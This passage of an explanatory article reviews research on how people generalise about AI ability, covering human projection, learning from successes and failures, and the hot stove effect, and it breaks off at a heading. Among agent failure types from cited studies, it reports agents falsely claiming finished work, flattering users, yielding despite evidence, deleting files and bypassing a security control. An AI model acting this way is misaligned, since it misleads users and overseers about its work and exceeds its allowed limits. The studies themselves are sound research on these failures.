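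He also thinks small gaps in ability can matter a lot. In one study he describes, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from many medical studies. The same work would have taken people about 12 years of labour. But the model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

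Pueyo and Mollick could both be right, since a model can be better than people at nearly every step of a job and still need a person to finish it. The evidence that the gaps are shrinking is reasonably good for reading and writing text, but weaker for work that requires memory or dealing with the outside world.

Users might not notice if the gaps did shrink. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the unevenness measured in tests with what users experience. A difference could mean that people don't know how to get a model to perform as well as it does in tests, or that the tests leave out tasks people give it.

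## How people generalise from one success or failure

Nobody can try an AI model on every task, so people use the few results they have seen to guess how it would do on others. They already judge one another this way. They wouldn't ask a new colleague who can't add two fractions to check the company's accounts, and they would assume that a colleague who can solve a difficult equation can also add.

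In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what they call human projection, in which people assume that what is hard or easy for them is also hard or easy for AI. Because AI's ability is uneven, this assumption can mislead people in both directions. Someone may dismiss a useful model over a silly mistake, or leave it unsupervised on simple work because it once did something brilliant.

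### Why an easy mistake seems so damning

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with a general model of how people judge ability, in which each person or AI has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to estimate pupils' ability in mathematics.

The model also needs a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property, which compares someone of high ability with someone of low ability. As tasks get harder, both succeed less often, but the able person's success rate falls more slowly, so the ratio between the two success rates grows. On easy tasks the able person hardly ever fails, so a failure there points strongly to low ability. In symbols, for any θ′ greater than θ and any δ′ greater than δ:

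p(θ′, δ′) ÷ p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) ÷ p(θ, δ)

[1 − p(θ′, δ′)] ÷ [1 − p(θ, δ′)] ≥ [1 − p(θ′, δ)] ÷ [1 − p(θ, δ)]

The upper line is about successes and the lower one about failures. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the lower line with ≤, but their prediction that easy failures do the most damage requires ≥.)

The invented success rates from the earlier Bayes' rule example satisfy both lines. In that example, a strong model succeeded at 40% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, and a weak model at 10% and 60%. The strong model is four times as likely as the weak one to pass a hard task, but only 1.5 times as likely to pass an easy one. It is two thirds as likely as the weak model to fail a hard task, and only a quarter as likely to fail an easy one.

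People who rely on those numbers will misjudge an AI if its results don't follow human difficulty. Suppose a strong AI succeeds at 80% of tasks and a weak one at 50%, regardless of how hard people find the tasks. Someone who thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and who projects human difficulty onto it, will interpret a result using the wrong success rates.

| What the person sees | Belief that the AI is strong, with projection | Correct belief |
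|---|---|---|
| It passes an easy task | 60% | 62% |
| It fails an easy task | 20% | 29% |
| It passes a hard task | 80% | 62% |
| It fails a hard task | 40% | 29% |

A person who generalises from one success or failure is too impressed when the AI succeeds at a hard task, too discouraged when it fails at an easy one, and too forgiving when it fails at a hard one.

People may also project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI as

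perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. If 10% of people fail a task, AI fails it 50% of the time and λ is 0.75, the person will expect AI to fail it 20% of the time. In their model, λ is larger when someone has only a vague idea of what AI finds hard, because they then rely more on what they know about people.

Projecting human difficulty onto AI can be a sensible way to start, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim it is irrational. A person who ignored how hard tasks are for humans would avoid some false conclusions but would have to learn about AI task by task, which could take much longer.

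### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

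ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the adults solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including those that hardly any adult got wrong. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

In one study, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve various problems, and 222 others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person would solve them. Participants tried each problem themselves before giving an estimate and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other.

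| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Change for each extra point of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% | −0.65 points |
| Expected success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | −0.32 points |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% | about −0.1 points, which chance could explain |

People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. As problems got harder, estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as estimates for a person, perhaps because participants partly allowed for the difference between people and AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found some evidence for another explanation. Among the participants who judged people, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates that fell by 0.35 points for each point of difficulty, nearly the same as the estimates for ChatGPT. So participants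 may have judged ChatGPT entirely as they would a person, while thinking that machines are good at mathematics.

In the next step, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a very hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a second problem, which was either easy or hard for people, and estimated its chance on the first problem again. As the model predicts, a success raised their estimates more when the second problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy.

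Judging by the averages Dreyfuss and Raux report, a success on a problem that is hard for people raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty for people therefore mattered less after failures, although the effect after failures is the one that would explain why people write off a chatbot over a silly mistake.

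This may be partly an effect of the study design, because people always had to predict performance on a hard problem. Success on another hard problem is relevant both as a sign of general ability and because the problems are alike. Failure on an easy problem is a sign of low ability, but people may have thought it less relevant to a hard problem. The failure might have mattered more if they had been predicting performance on an easy problem.

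### All or nothing

Someone who thinks of AI as having a single level of ability may also give it the wrong jobs. Suppose people do better than AI at easy problems and worse at hard ones. A manager who thinks this way will see the AI beat people at hard problems, decide that it has more ability, and conclude that it must beat them at easy problems too.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a manager can never settle on using AI for just one kind of problem. A settled choice must be the best one given the manager's beliefs, and those beliefs must fit the results of that choice as well as possible. Under full projection, a choice can meet both requirements only if the manager uses AI for everything or for nothing. Using it for nothing can always meet them, because a manager who never uses AI never sees a result that might change their mind.

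In the experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve a problem, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had solved it. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time, and half were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI succeeded at 66% of each kind. At the end, participants decided who should do ten further problems of each kind.

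One group of 59 people encountered an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. Another group of 58 encountered a "black box", which the instructions described without human traits.

| Final decision | Expected successes out of 20 | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |

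When the AI was described as a black box, the share of people who used it for everything fell by 19 percentage points, and the share who made the best choice rose by 18. The share who gave it nothing to do did not rise, although it should have if the description had merely made people distrust AI. The description did lower their expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for that. They conclude that making AI seem human can backfire, because it encourages users to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

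The experiment was small, and an earlier version with 309 participants only partly supports its result. In that version the black box also reduced full adoption, but it didn't increase the share of participants who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think some participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later version. That change is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the first result.

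More than half of the people who dealt with Morgan also ended up splitting the work, which, under the theory, a full projector would never settle on. Projection may have slowed them down, but after 60 results most of them had noticed that the AI was better at one kind of problem than the other. The remaining mistake, using AI for everything, lost participants only about one success in 20, so they had little chance of noticing it. Giving everything to people would have lost them more than four in 20.

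### Mistakes that a person would not make

People can judge an AI tool by which mistakes a human would make, as well as by which tasks a human would find difficult. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, answers a question by matching it to a collection of staff-checked questions and answers. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to some other question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who misheard the question could more easily have given the first.

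Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like these. In each pair, two users asked the same thing in different words and got answers that parents rated equally useless. The parents also rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way, and they judged one answer in each pair much more reasonable than the other.

The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents five conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were useful, and the last two were either both reasonable mistakes or both unreasonable ones.

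| | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

After the unreasonable mistakes, parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. The effect on later use is less certain because the percentages represent about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. But the choice of link shows that the kind of mistake affected people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

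It is harder to say whether the parents were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they read too much into the odd answers, because Dewey always shows the answer that scores highest on its own measure of a good match, and most of its answers are useful. Still, someone who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food has learned that this measure can differ greatly from their own idea of a good match. That seems a fair reason for a little extra doubt. To find out how much doubt is justified, researchers would have to compare several chatbots and see whether those that make stranger mistakes also make more of them.

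### What depends on the age of the model

ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when Dreyfuss and Raux published their results. They found that people predict how well AI will do on a problem from how hard it is for humans. This finding is about people, so a better model doesn't overturn it, but how accurate their predictions are depends on the model. If a newer model failed only at problems that people also find hard, human difficulty would be a good guide to its performance.

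Dreyfuss and Raux say the mismatch persists in better models, but the tests they cite date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, even the best model often failed Wu and colleagues' trap questions. Such gaps therefore still exist, though this result doesn't show how often users run into them.

The researchers fixed the AI's success rate in the delegation experiment, so the results don't depend on what current models can do in mathematics. The experiment shows how people cope with an AI whose strengths differ from theirs. Dewey's mistakes come from matching questions to prepared answers, so they may differ from those of a chatbot that writes a new answer each time.

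### Which answers change which beliefs

What people infer from a model's answer can depend on the question's subject as well as its difficulty. A person who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to be good at mathematics too, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues tried to map these inferences across many subjects. Their human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

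The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks covered academic and professional subjects such as law and mathematics, and the other 22 came from a set of reasoning tests chosen because language models did poorly on them. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers didn't tell them which model it was.

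In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues collected the data in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. As a result, the final data contain far more changes of mind than randomly chosen pairs would have produced.

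BERT became fairly good at predicting which pairs of questions had changed people's beliefs. Given one pair that had and one that hadn't, it picked the right pair about 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the AI being judged had answered correctly managed 60%, and GPT-4, given ten examples, managed 64%. People's inferences about AI therefore follow a pattern.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief, compared with 32% for a right answer. Much like human projection, BERT also predicted that people are unlikely to change their view of how well a model knows chemistry if it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but are more likely to if it gets the question wrong.

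Dreyfuss and Raux think their model helps explain why most pairs had no effect. People may expect someone who is good at mathematics to be good at physics, but not necessarily at literature. If so, they project onto AI a human pattern of talents as well as a human scale of difficulty. Vafa and colleagues' data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

### How a better model can mislead people more

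Vafa and colleagues give an example of how improvement can make a model harder to use well. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user correctly trusts the first model with arithmetic alone, and all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, trusts it with all three subjects, and gets wrong answers in single-variable calculus. The second model therefore makes more mistakes on the work it is given, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

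To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models, and compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers. They scored each prediction as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the estimated belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. A user who cares equally about missed opportunities and mistakes has an α of 1 and uses the model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right. A user with an α of 99 uses it only above 99%. The table gives average scores for three of the models, with higher scores meaning that people predict the model better.

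| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (the smallest size tested) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of all eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence. People see such a model succeed, raise their opinion of it, and then trust it on some questions it can't answer. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out a football player's position after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player.

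The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it gets worse in larger models is weak. At the 99% threshold, the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca differed by only 0.013, and those scores depend on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 still did best at the 90% threshold.

The strictest score also barely reflects how many mistakes a model makes, which most users would care about. It puts so much weight on wrong answers that it almost entirely measures how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also divide by the total weight of the questions, so making fewer mistakes barely raises a model's score. GPT-4's low score therefore means that people were slightly worse at predicting its mistakes, not that it made more of them.

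In work where a single error can have serious consequences, it matters whether people can predict a model's failures, as well as how often it fails. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that fails more often if staff can tell beforehand when it will fail. If staff check everything, they will probably want the model that is right most often.

### An experiment in which easy mistakes cost no more

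Human projection implies that an AI should lose more users by failing at easy tasks than by failing equally often at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected this result but did not find it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

In one study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and half included a complication such as a fork. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

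Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents.

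| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors clearly lowered the bids. Bids differed by about one cent, after rounding, between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones, and chance could easily explain that difference. The effect of errors on easy diagrams also didn't grow when people saw more of them.

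This isn't strong evidence that people treat easy and hard mistakes alike. The margin of error allows for a real difference of roughly three cents, about as much as the effect of two extra errors. Dreyfuss and Raux measured an effect for failures of about 5 percentage points of expected success, which would be worth only 2.5 cents with a 50-cent reward. The two experiments are therefore compatible if people penalise easy mistakes only slightly more than hard ones.

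Anthis and colleagues also found signs of projection in their other results. They asked people before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, for example whether it makes them more productive. Errors on easy diagrams lowered these expectations more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while heavier consumers of AI news and stories did not.

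If that last pattern is real, people who hear a lot about AI may have learned to expect silly mistakes from capable models, which would weaken projection over time. Vafa and colleagues likewise expected that people might generalise differently as they got to know the technology. But Anthis and colleagues found the pattern while exploring their data rather than in a planned test, so it needs confirming.

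The researchers' explanation is that people can cope with a strange pattern of mistakes if they can see the pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, yet people have no trouble knowing when to use one. In the experiment, the tool failed only on simple diagrams, and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could have worked out the pattern. This is much harder for people who meet a chatbot's mistakes one at a time, months apart and on unrelated subjects.

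The average bid could also have hidden what participants learned. Someone who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams might have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving their average unchanged. The "hard" diagrams also weren't very hard. Most people could copy a chart with seven boxes, while about three quarters of adults failed the hard problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used to show ChatGPT failing. A smaller gap in difficulty should produce a smaller effect.

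The evidence for projection is strongest for what people expect before they see any results and for how much a success on a hard task impresses them. It is weaker for how much a mistake on an easy task lowers their opinion of the AI, especially when they see several results in a row. Anthis and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment in which some people see errors that follow an obvious pattern and others see errors that look random.

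### Expectations carried from one task to the next

People also carry their opinion of an AI from one kind of task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 American adults to do three unrelated tasks with the same simulated AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers and varied the order of the tasks.

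Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing that the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing that it is right 35% of the time. When both turn to planning a trip, the first person's estimate will start 15 to 20 points higher than the second's, even though neither has seen the AI plan anything.

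Some of this link may come from general optimism. People who were more inclined to trust automation began the tasks with higher estimates, and an optimistic person would give high estimates in every task. Biswas and colleagues allowed for a different baseline for each participant, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it, because each person changed tasks only twice.

They treat a complete reset as the rational response to a new, unrelated task. That is right for their simulated assistant, whose accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another, but it is less obviously right for a real model. A chatbot that does well at grammar may have been trained with more data and computing power than one that does badly, and this could help it plan trips too. How much people should carry over depends on how strongly a model's abilities are correlated. This is unknown, which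 also makes human projection hard to judge.

Within each task, people learned slowly. Their estimates moved in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends. Biswas and colleagues calculated the recommended step as

step = (result − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of results seen so far. The remaining term, n₀, measures how firmly someone held their opinion at the start, as if they had already seen that many results. The researchers worked it out from people's own statements about how far one success or failure would change their minds. For example, someone who begins at 60% with an n₀ of 4 should move up by 0.4 ÷ 5, or 8 points, after one success. Someone who learns at half the recommended rate would move up by 4.

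Participants were similarly cautious in their bids for Anthis and colleagues' diagram tool. When the tool made five errors in ten instead of one, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, although the 40-point drop in the success rate was worth 20 cents with a 50-cent reward. Bids are a rougher measure, because participants had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and might have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

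Slow learning and carry-over make the order of someone's experiences important. A person who starts with a task the AI is bad at will expect little of it on the next one, and ten good results may not fully correct that expectation. Participants mostly chose between the AI and themselves based on how accurate they thought it was, so their expectations also affected how much they used it. In the experiment, they saw the AI's answer whichever they chose, but someone who decides not to ask a real chatbot gets no answer that could correct their expectations.

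When an AI tool fails, people must also decide what to blame. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, recruited through a university, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up information and plan a visit to a city. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for not writing a better request. People who blame themselves have little reason to lower their opinion of the AI, however often it fails.

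Many of the 20 also believed that Copilot would give the same answer if they asked the same question later, as long as its sources hadn't changed. This belief also generalises, from one attempt to every future attempt at the same task. For a model that succeeds only some of the time, that can be as misleading as generalising from physics to literature.

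## Why striking episodes and early failures last

A striking episode with an AI tool can influence someone's beliefs in three ways. They may recall it more easily than an ordinary result, and they may give it more weight when they do. If it went badly, they may also stop using the tool and so never see the results that would have changed their mind.

Suppose an agent completes 99 of 100 jobs and deletes a folder of photographs during the other. A user who can recall only ten of the jobs, including that one, might put the failure rate at 10% instead of 1%. Another user remembers all 100 but counts the lost photographs as heavily as ten ordinary failures, which gives a rate of about 9%. A third stops using agents and still has the same opinion of them two years later. A written log would help the first user, but not the third, who has no new jobs to record.

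Giving striking episodes extra weight is a mistake only when someone is estimating how often an agent fails. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their files should care more about a deleted folder than about a clumsy sentence.

### Which failures people remember

People judge poorly from the examples that come to mind (the availability heuristic) if the memorable failures aren't the common ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied this among 73 people, most of whom use agents very often. The researchers had used Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents handle a job differently from what the user wanted, such as ignoring an instruction or claiming to have done something they hadn't.

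When asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each person then read short scenarios about five of the types and said whether they had experienced them. With this prompting, every type was recognised by at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type was not clearly related to how many had experienced it.

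This mismatch is partly due to the question, which asked for only one episode. People may have chosen the worst, and many wouldn't think of flattery as a failure until a researcher called it one. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so a weak relationship would also have been hard to detect.

Complaints on Reddit were also a poor guide to which failures are common. Only about 1% of the failures people reported there involved an agent giving in to a user despite contrary evidence, but 15 of the 17 people who read about this failure had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. Someone who learns about agents from such posts could know much more about dramatic failures than routine ones.

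### Whether vivid episodes count for more

The psychologists Nisbett and Ross defined vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture and close in time or space. A chatbot telling a man to leave his car at home when he goes to the car wash fits this definition better than a table of test scores. Psychologists have had trouble showing that vivid information is more persuasive, even though it seems obvious that it should be.

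In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of vividness and concluded that its effect on persuasion was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes two later experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. If AI stories work the same way, someone who sees a video of a chatbot's blunder may overestimate how many other people it has convinced.

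Vividness can even make a message less persuasive. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) had people come across messages about social issues as if by accident, so that they had little reason to pay attention. These people remembered the vivid messages less well and found them less convincing. The colourful details seemed to make the argument harder to take in.

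Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that, on average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that someone who reads a vivid message will end up closer to the message's position than someone who reads a plain one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the studies that had the most extreme results, the effect on attitudes was 0.17, or about 55%. Even this may be too high, because the researchers had to leave out studies that reported no effect but didn't give the averages.

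In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers. They found that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do when emotions run high, for example when the subject is a severe threat, people's health or something that affects them personally, and that statistics are more persuasive when people are less emotionally involved.

Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork. They suggest that a story about a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice could outweigh figures on how often its advice is sound, while a story about a chatbot miscounting letters probably wouldn't. They also suggest that a striking success, such as an agent finishing a weekend's work in half an hour, has less extra influence than people might assume.

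But these studies mostly tested messages that somebody else had written. People also learn from their own experience how a tool handles their kind of work, so they may be right to give that experience more weight than a stranger's story. The studies don't show how much more weight people give it, or whether they give it too much.

### How quitting preserves a mistake

Mark Twain wrote about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this kind of learning. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. If they think too highly of something, they find out when they try it again, but if they think too little of it, their mistake lasts because they avoid it.

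Early failures can have a lasting effect even when people remember and weigh their experience correctly. Suppose an AI tool succeeds at 70% of the jobs people give it, and everyone tries it three times and quits if at least two of the tries fail. The chance of exactly two failures is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and the chance of three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 22% of people therefore quit, having seen the tool work at most once. The others each use it 27 more times.

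| | Share of people | Average success rate seen after 3 tries | Average success rate seen by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept using the tool | 78% | 81% | 71% |
| Quit after 3 tries | 22% | 29% | 29% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 62% |

After three tries, the people who keep using the tool overestimate its success rate and those who quit underestimate it, but the average estimate is exactly right. With more use, the first group's estimate falls almost to the true rate of 70%, while the second group's stays at 29%. The average estimate therefore ends at 62%, although everyone has counted their own results correctly.

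The gap grows when the tool improves. If developers raise the success rate to 90%, people who have already quit won't see the improvement. Someone who first tries the tool after that has only a 2.8% chance of quitting. Under the same rule, someone who tried it early was almost eight times as likely to quit.

For each person, quitting may still be sensible. Imagine that half the tools on the market are good ones that succeed 70% of the time, and half are bad ones that succeed 30% of the time. Under the same rule, people would quit 22% of the good tools and 78% of the bad ones. A tool that someone quit would therefore have about a 78% chance of being bad, which is a good reason not to spend more time on it. But people who quit a good tool can't tell that they did.

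### Using a tool less without giving it up

Many people who are disappointed with a tool still use it sometimes. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the same bias arises when people use something less after a bad start, even if they don't stop.

In Denrell's example, a learner gets two results drawn from a bell curve with a true average of zero. If the two results average above zero, the learner collects ten more, and otherwise only one more. An AI equivalent could be a tool that neither saves nor wastes time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes between jobs. Denrell's formula implies that users will on average believe they lose about 3 minutes per job. About 59% of them will believe that the tool wastes time.

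Early failures affect a user's average result more than early successes do, because people who start badly use the tool fewer times afterward. For example, if a user saves 20 minutes on each of the first two jobs and then does ten more that on average neither save nor lose time, the average gain over all 12 is about 3 minutes per job. If a user loses 20 minutes on each of the first two and then does only one more, which breaks even, the average loss over the three is about 13 minutes per job.

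The bias disappears once people collect enough results, but it is larger when results vary more. If the standard deviation were 40 minutes, the average user would believe they lose almost 6 minutes per job. The bias should therefore be larger for a tool that works very well one day and is useless the next than for a consistent tool with the same average. This would apply to AI tools with uneven ability, although Denrell didn't test any.

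Denrell proves that most people who collect more results when they are hopeful will end up rating the tool they tried below the average for such tools, even if they use Bayes' rule and know how much the quality of such tools varies. Their beliefs are still right on average, because a minority will end up with much higher opinions.

How well the theory describes real people is less certain. Denrell says experiments support it well, while Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, describes earlier research on decisions from experience as mixed. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a study which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the theory, but a bankruptcy is also memorable, so the executives might have become cautious because they kept thinking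 about it.

### Why enthusiasts' mistakes are easier to correct

A person who overrates an AI tool keeps using it and so keeps getting evidence about how well it works. In the 70% example, people who kept using the tool went from overestimating it by 11 points to overestimating it by only 1. Enthusiasts have this advantage even if they are no more careful or open-minded than sceptics.

They lose that advantage when they can't see the failures. One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues found out later that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. If the user had never looked, they would have counted the job as another success. Across the 23 types of failure, participants expected the most serious ones to be the hardest to notice. Continued use therefore corrects overconfidence about visible failures, such as an agent stopping halfway through a job,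 better than it corrects overconfidence about hidden ones, such as an agent bypassing a security control.

Continued use also doesn't help with tasks that an enthusiast has stopped trying. The Los Angeles Times article *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* describes Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana who uses ChatGPT to make heated letters and emails more diplomatic. She has also tried AI for legal research, including tools built for lawyers, and found that it tends to invent information.

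In legal research, that is a good reason for caution. But if Bloch uses AI only for letters from now on, she won't find out whether the research tools have improved. A daily user can have up-to-date beliefs about one task and two-year-old beliefs about another without noticing.

### Workers who tried AI and gave up

Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 American employees gives some idea of how many people stop using AI after a disappointment. Among workers who have AI tools available but don't use them, about a quarter said they had used AI at work and didn't find it helpful, according to the Los Angeles Times. That figure is a share of current non-users, so it isn't directly comparable to the 22% in the worked example, which is a share of everyone who tried the tool.

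Other reasons were more common among non-users. Kemp reports in *AI in the Workplace* that 46% prefer to keep working as they do now, 43% are ethically opposed to using AI and 39% don't believe it can help with their work. People could give more than one reason. Only about 25% had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, so at least 14% of non-users don't believe AI can help them even though they haven't had that experience. They may never have started using AI, which a theory about early failures doesn't explain.

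Gallup's figures also don't show whether the people who gave up on AI had bad luck with it or rightly judged that it was little use to them. AI is less useful in some jobs than others. Among service workers who use it, 45% said it had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with about 60% of users in management, health care and technology. To tell bad luck from good judgement, researchers would have to ask people which tool they tried, when, on what work and how many times.

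Other people can lead someone back to a tool they would otherwise have avoided. *Hot Stove Effect* gives as examples friends, whose activities people join, and bosses, who tell people what to do. Kemp's figures are consistent with this. In organisations that provide AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. But managers may be more supportive where AI already works well, so their support might not explain the whole difference.

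Denrell and March found that whatever protects people from rejecting good options too early also makes them more likely to persist with bad ones. An employer who makes everyone retry an AI tool every few months will win back some people who gave up too soon, but will also waste the time of those who were right to give up.

### When people see an algorithm make a mistake

How many people quit depends on how many failures they tolerate. If users of the 70% tool quit after one failure in three tries, about 66% would leave, compared with 22% if they quit after two failures. People who expect machines to be perfect might quit after one failure, even if they would keep a human assistant with the same record.

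Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called one such tendency algorithm aversion. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The same person could show both tendencies, expecting a machine to do better at first and then losing faith once it makes a mistake.

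Which tendency is stronger can also depend on the situation. Anthis and colleagues list several influences, including whether a task seems objective or subjective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether its makers present it as a novice or an expert. They note that much of the evidence comes from conventional tools, such as those that only classify products as defective or not. When a chatbot writes a flawed but fixable report, the user has more options than accepting or rejecting it.

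Bids for the AI diagram tool fell only slightly as errors increased, so there is little sign that people overreacted. But the experiment didn't test algorithm aversion, because it had no human adviser for comparison. Participants also had to watch all ten attempts before bidding, so they couldn't give up on the tool after its first mistake, the way people can with a real tool.

### How experienced users react when agents fail

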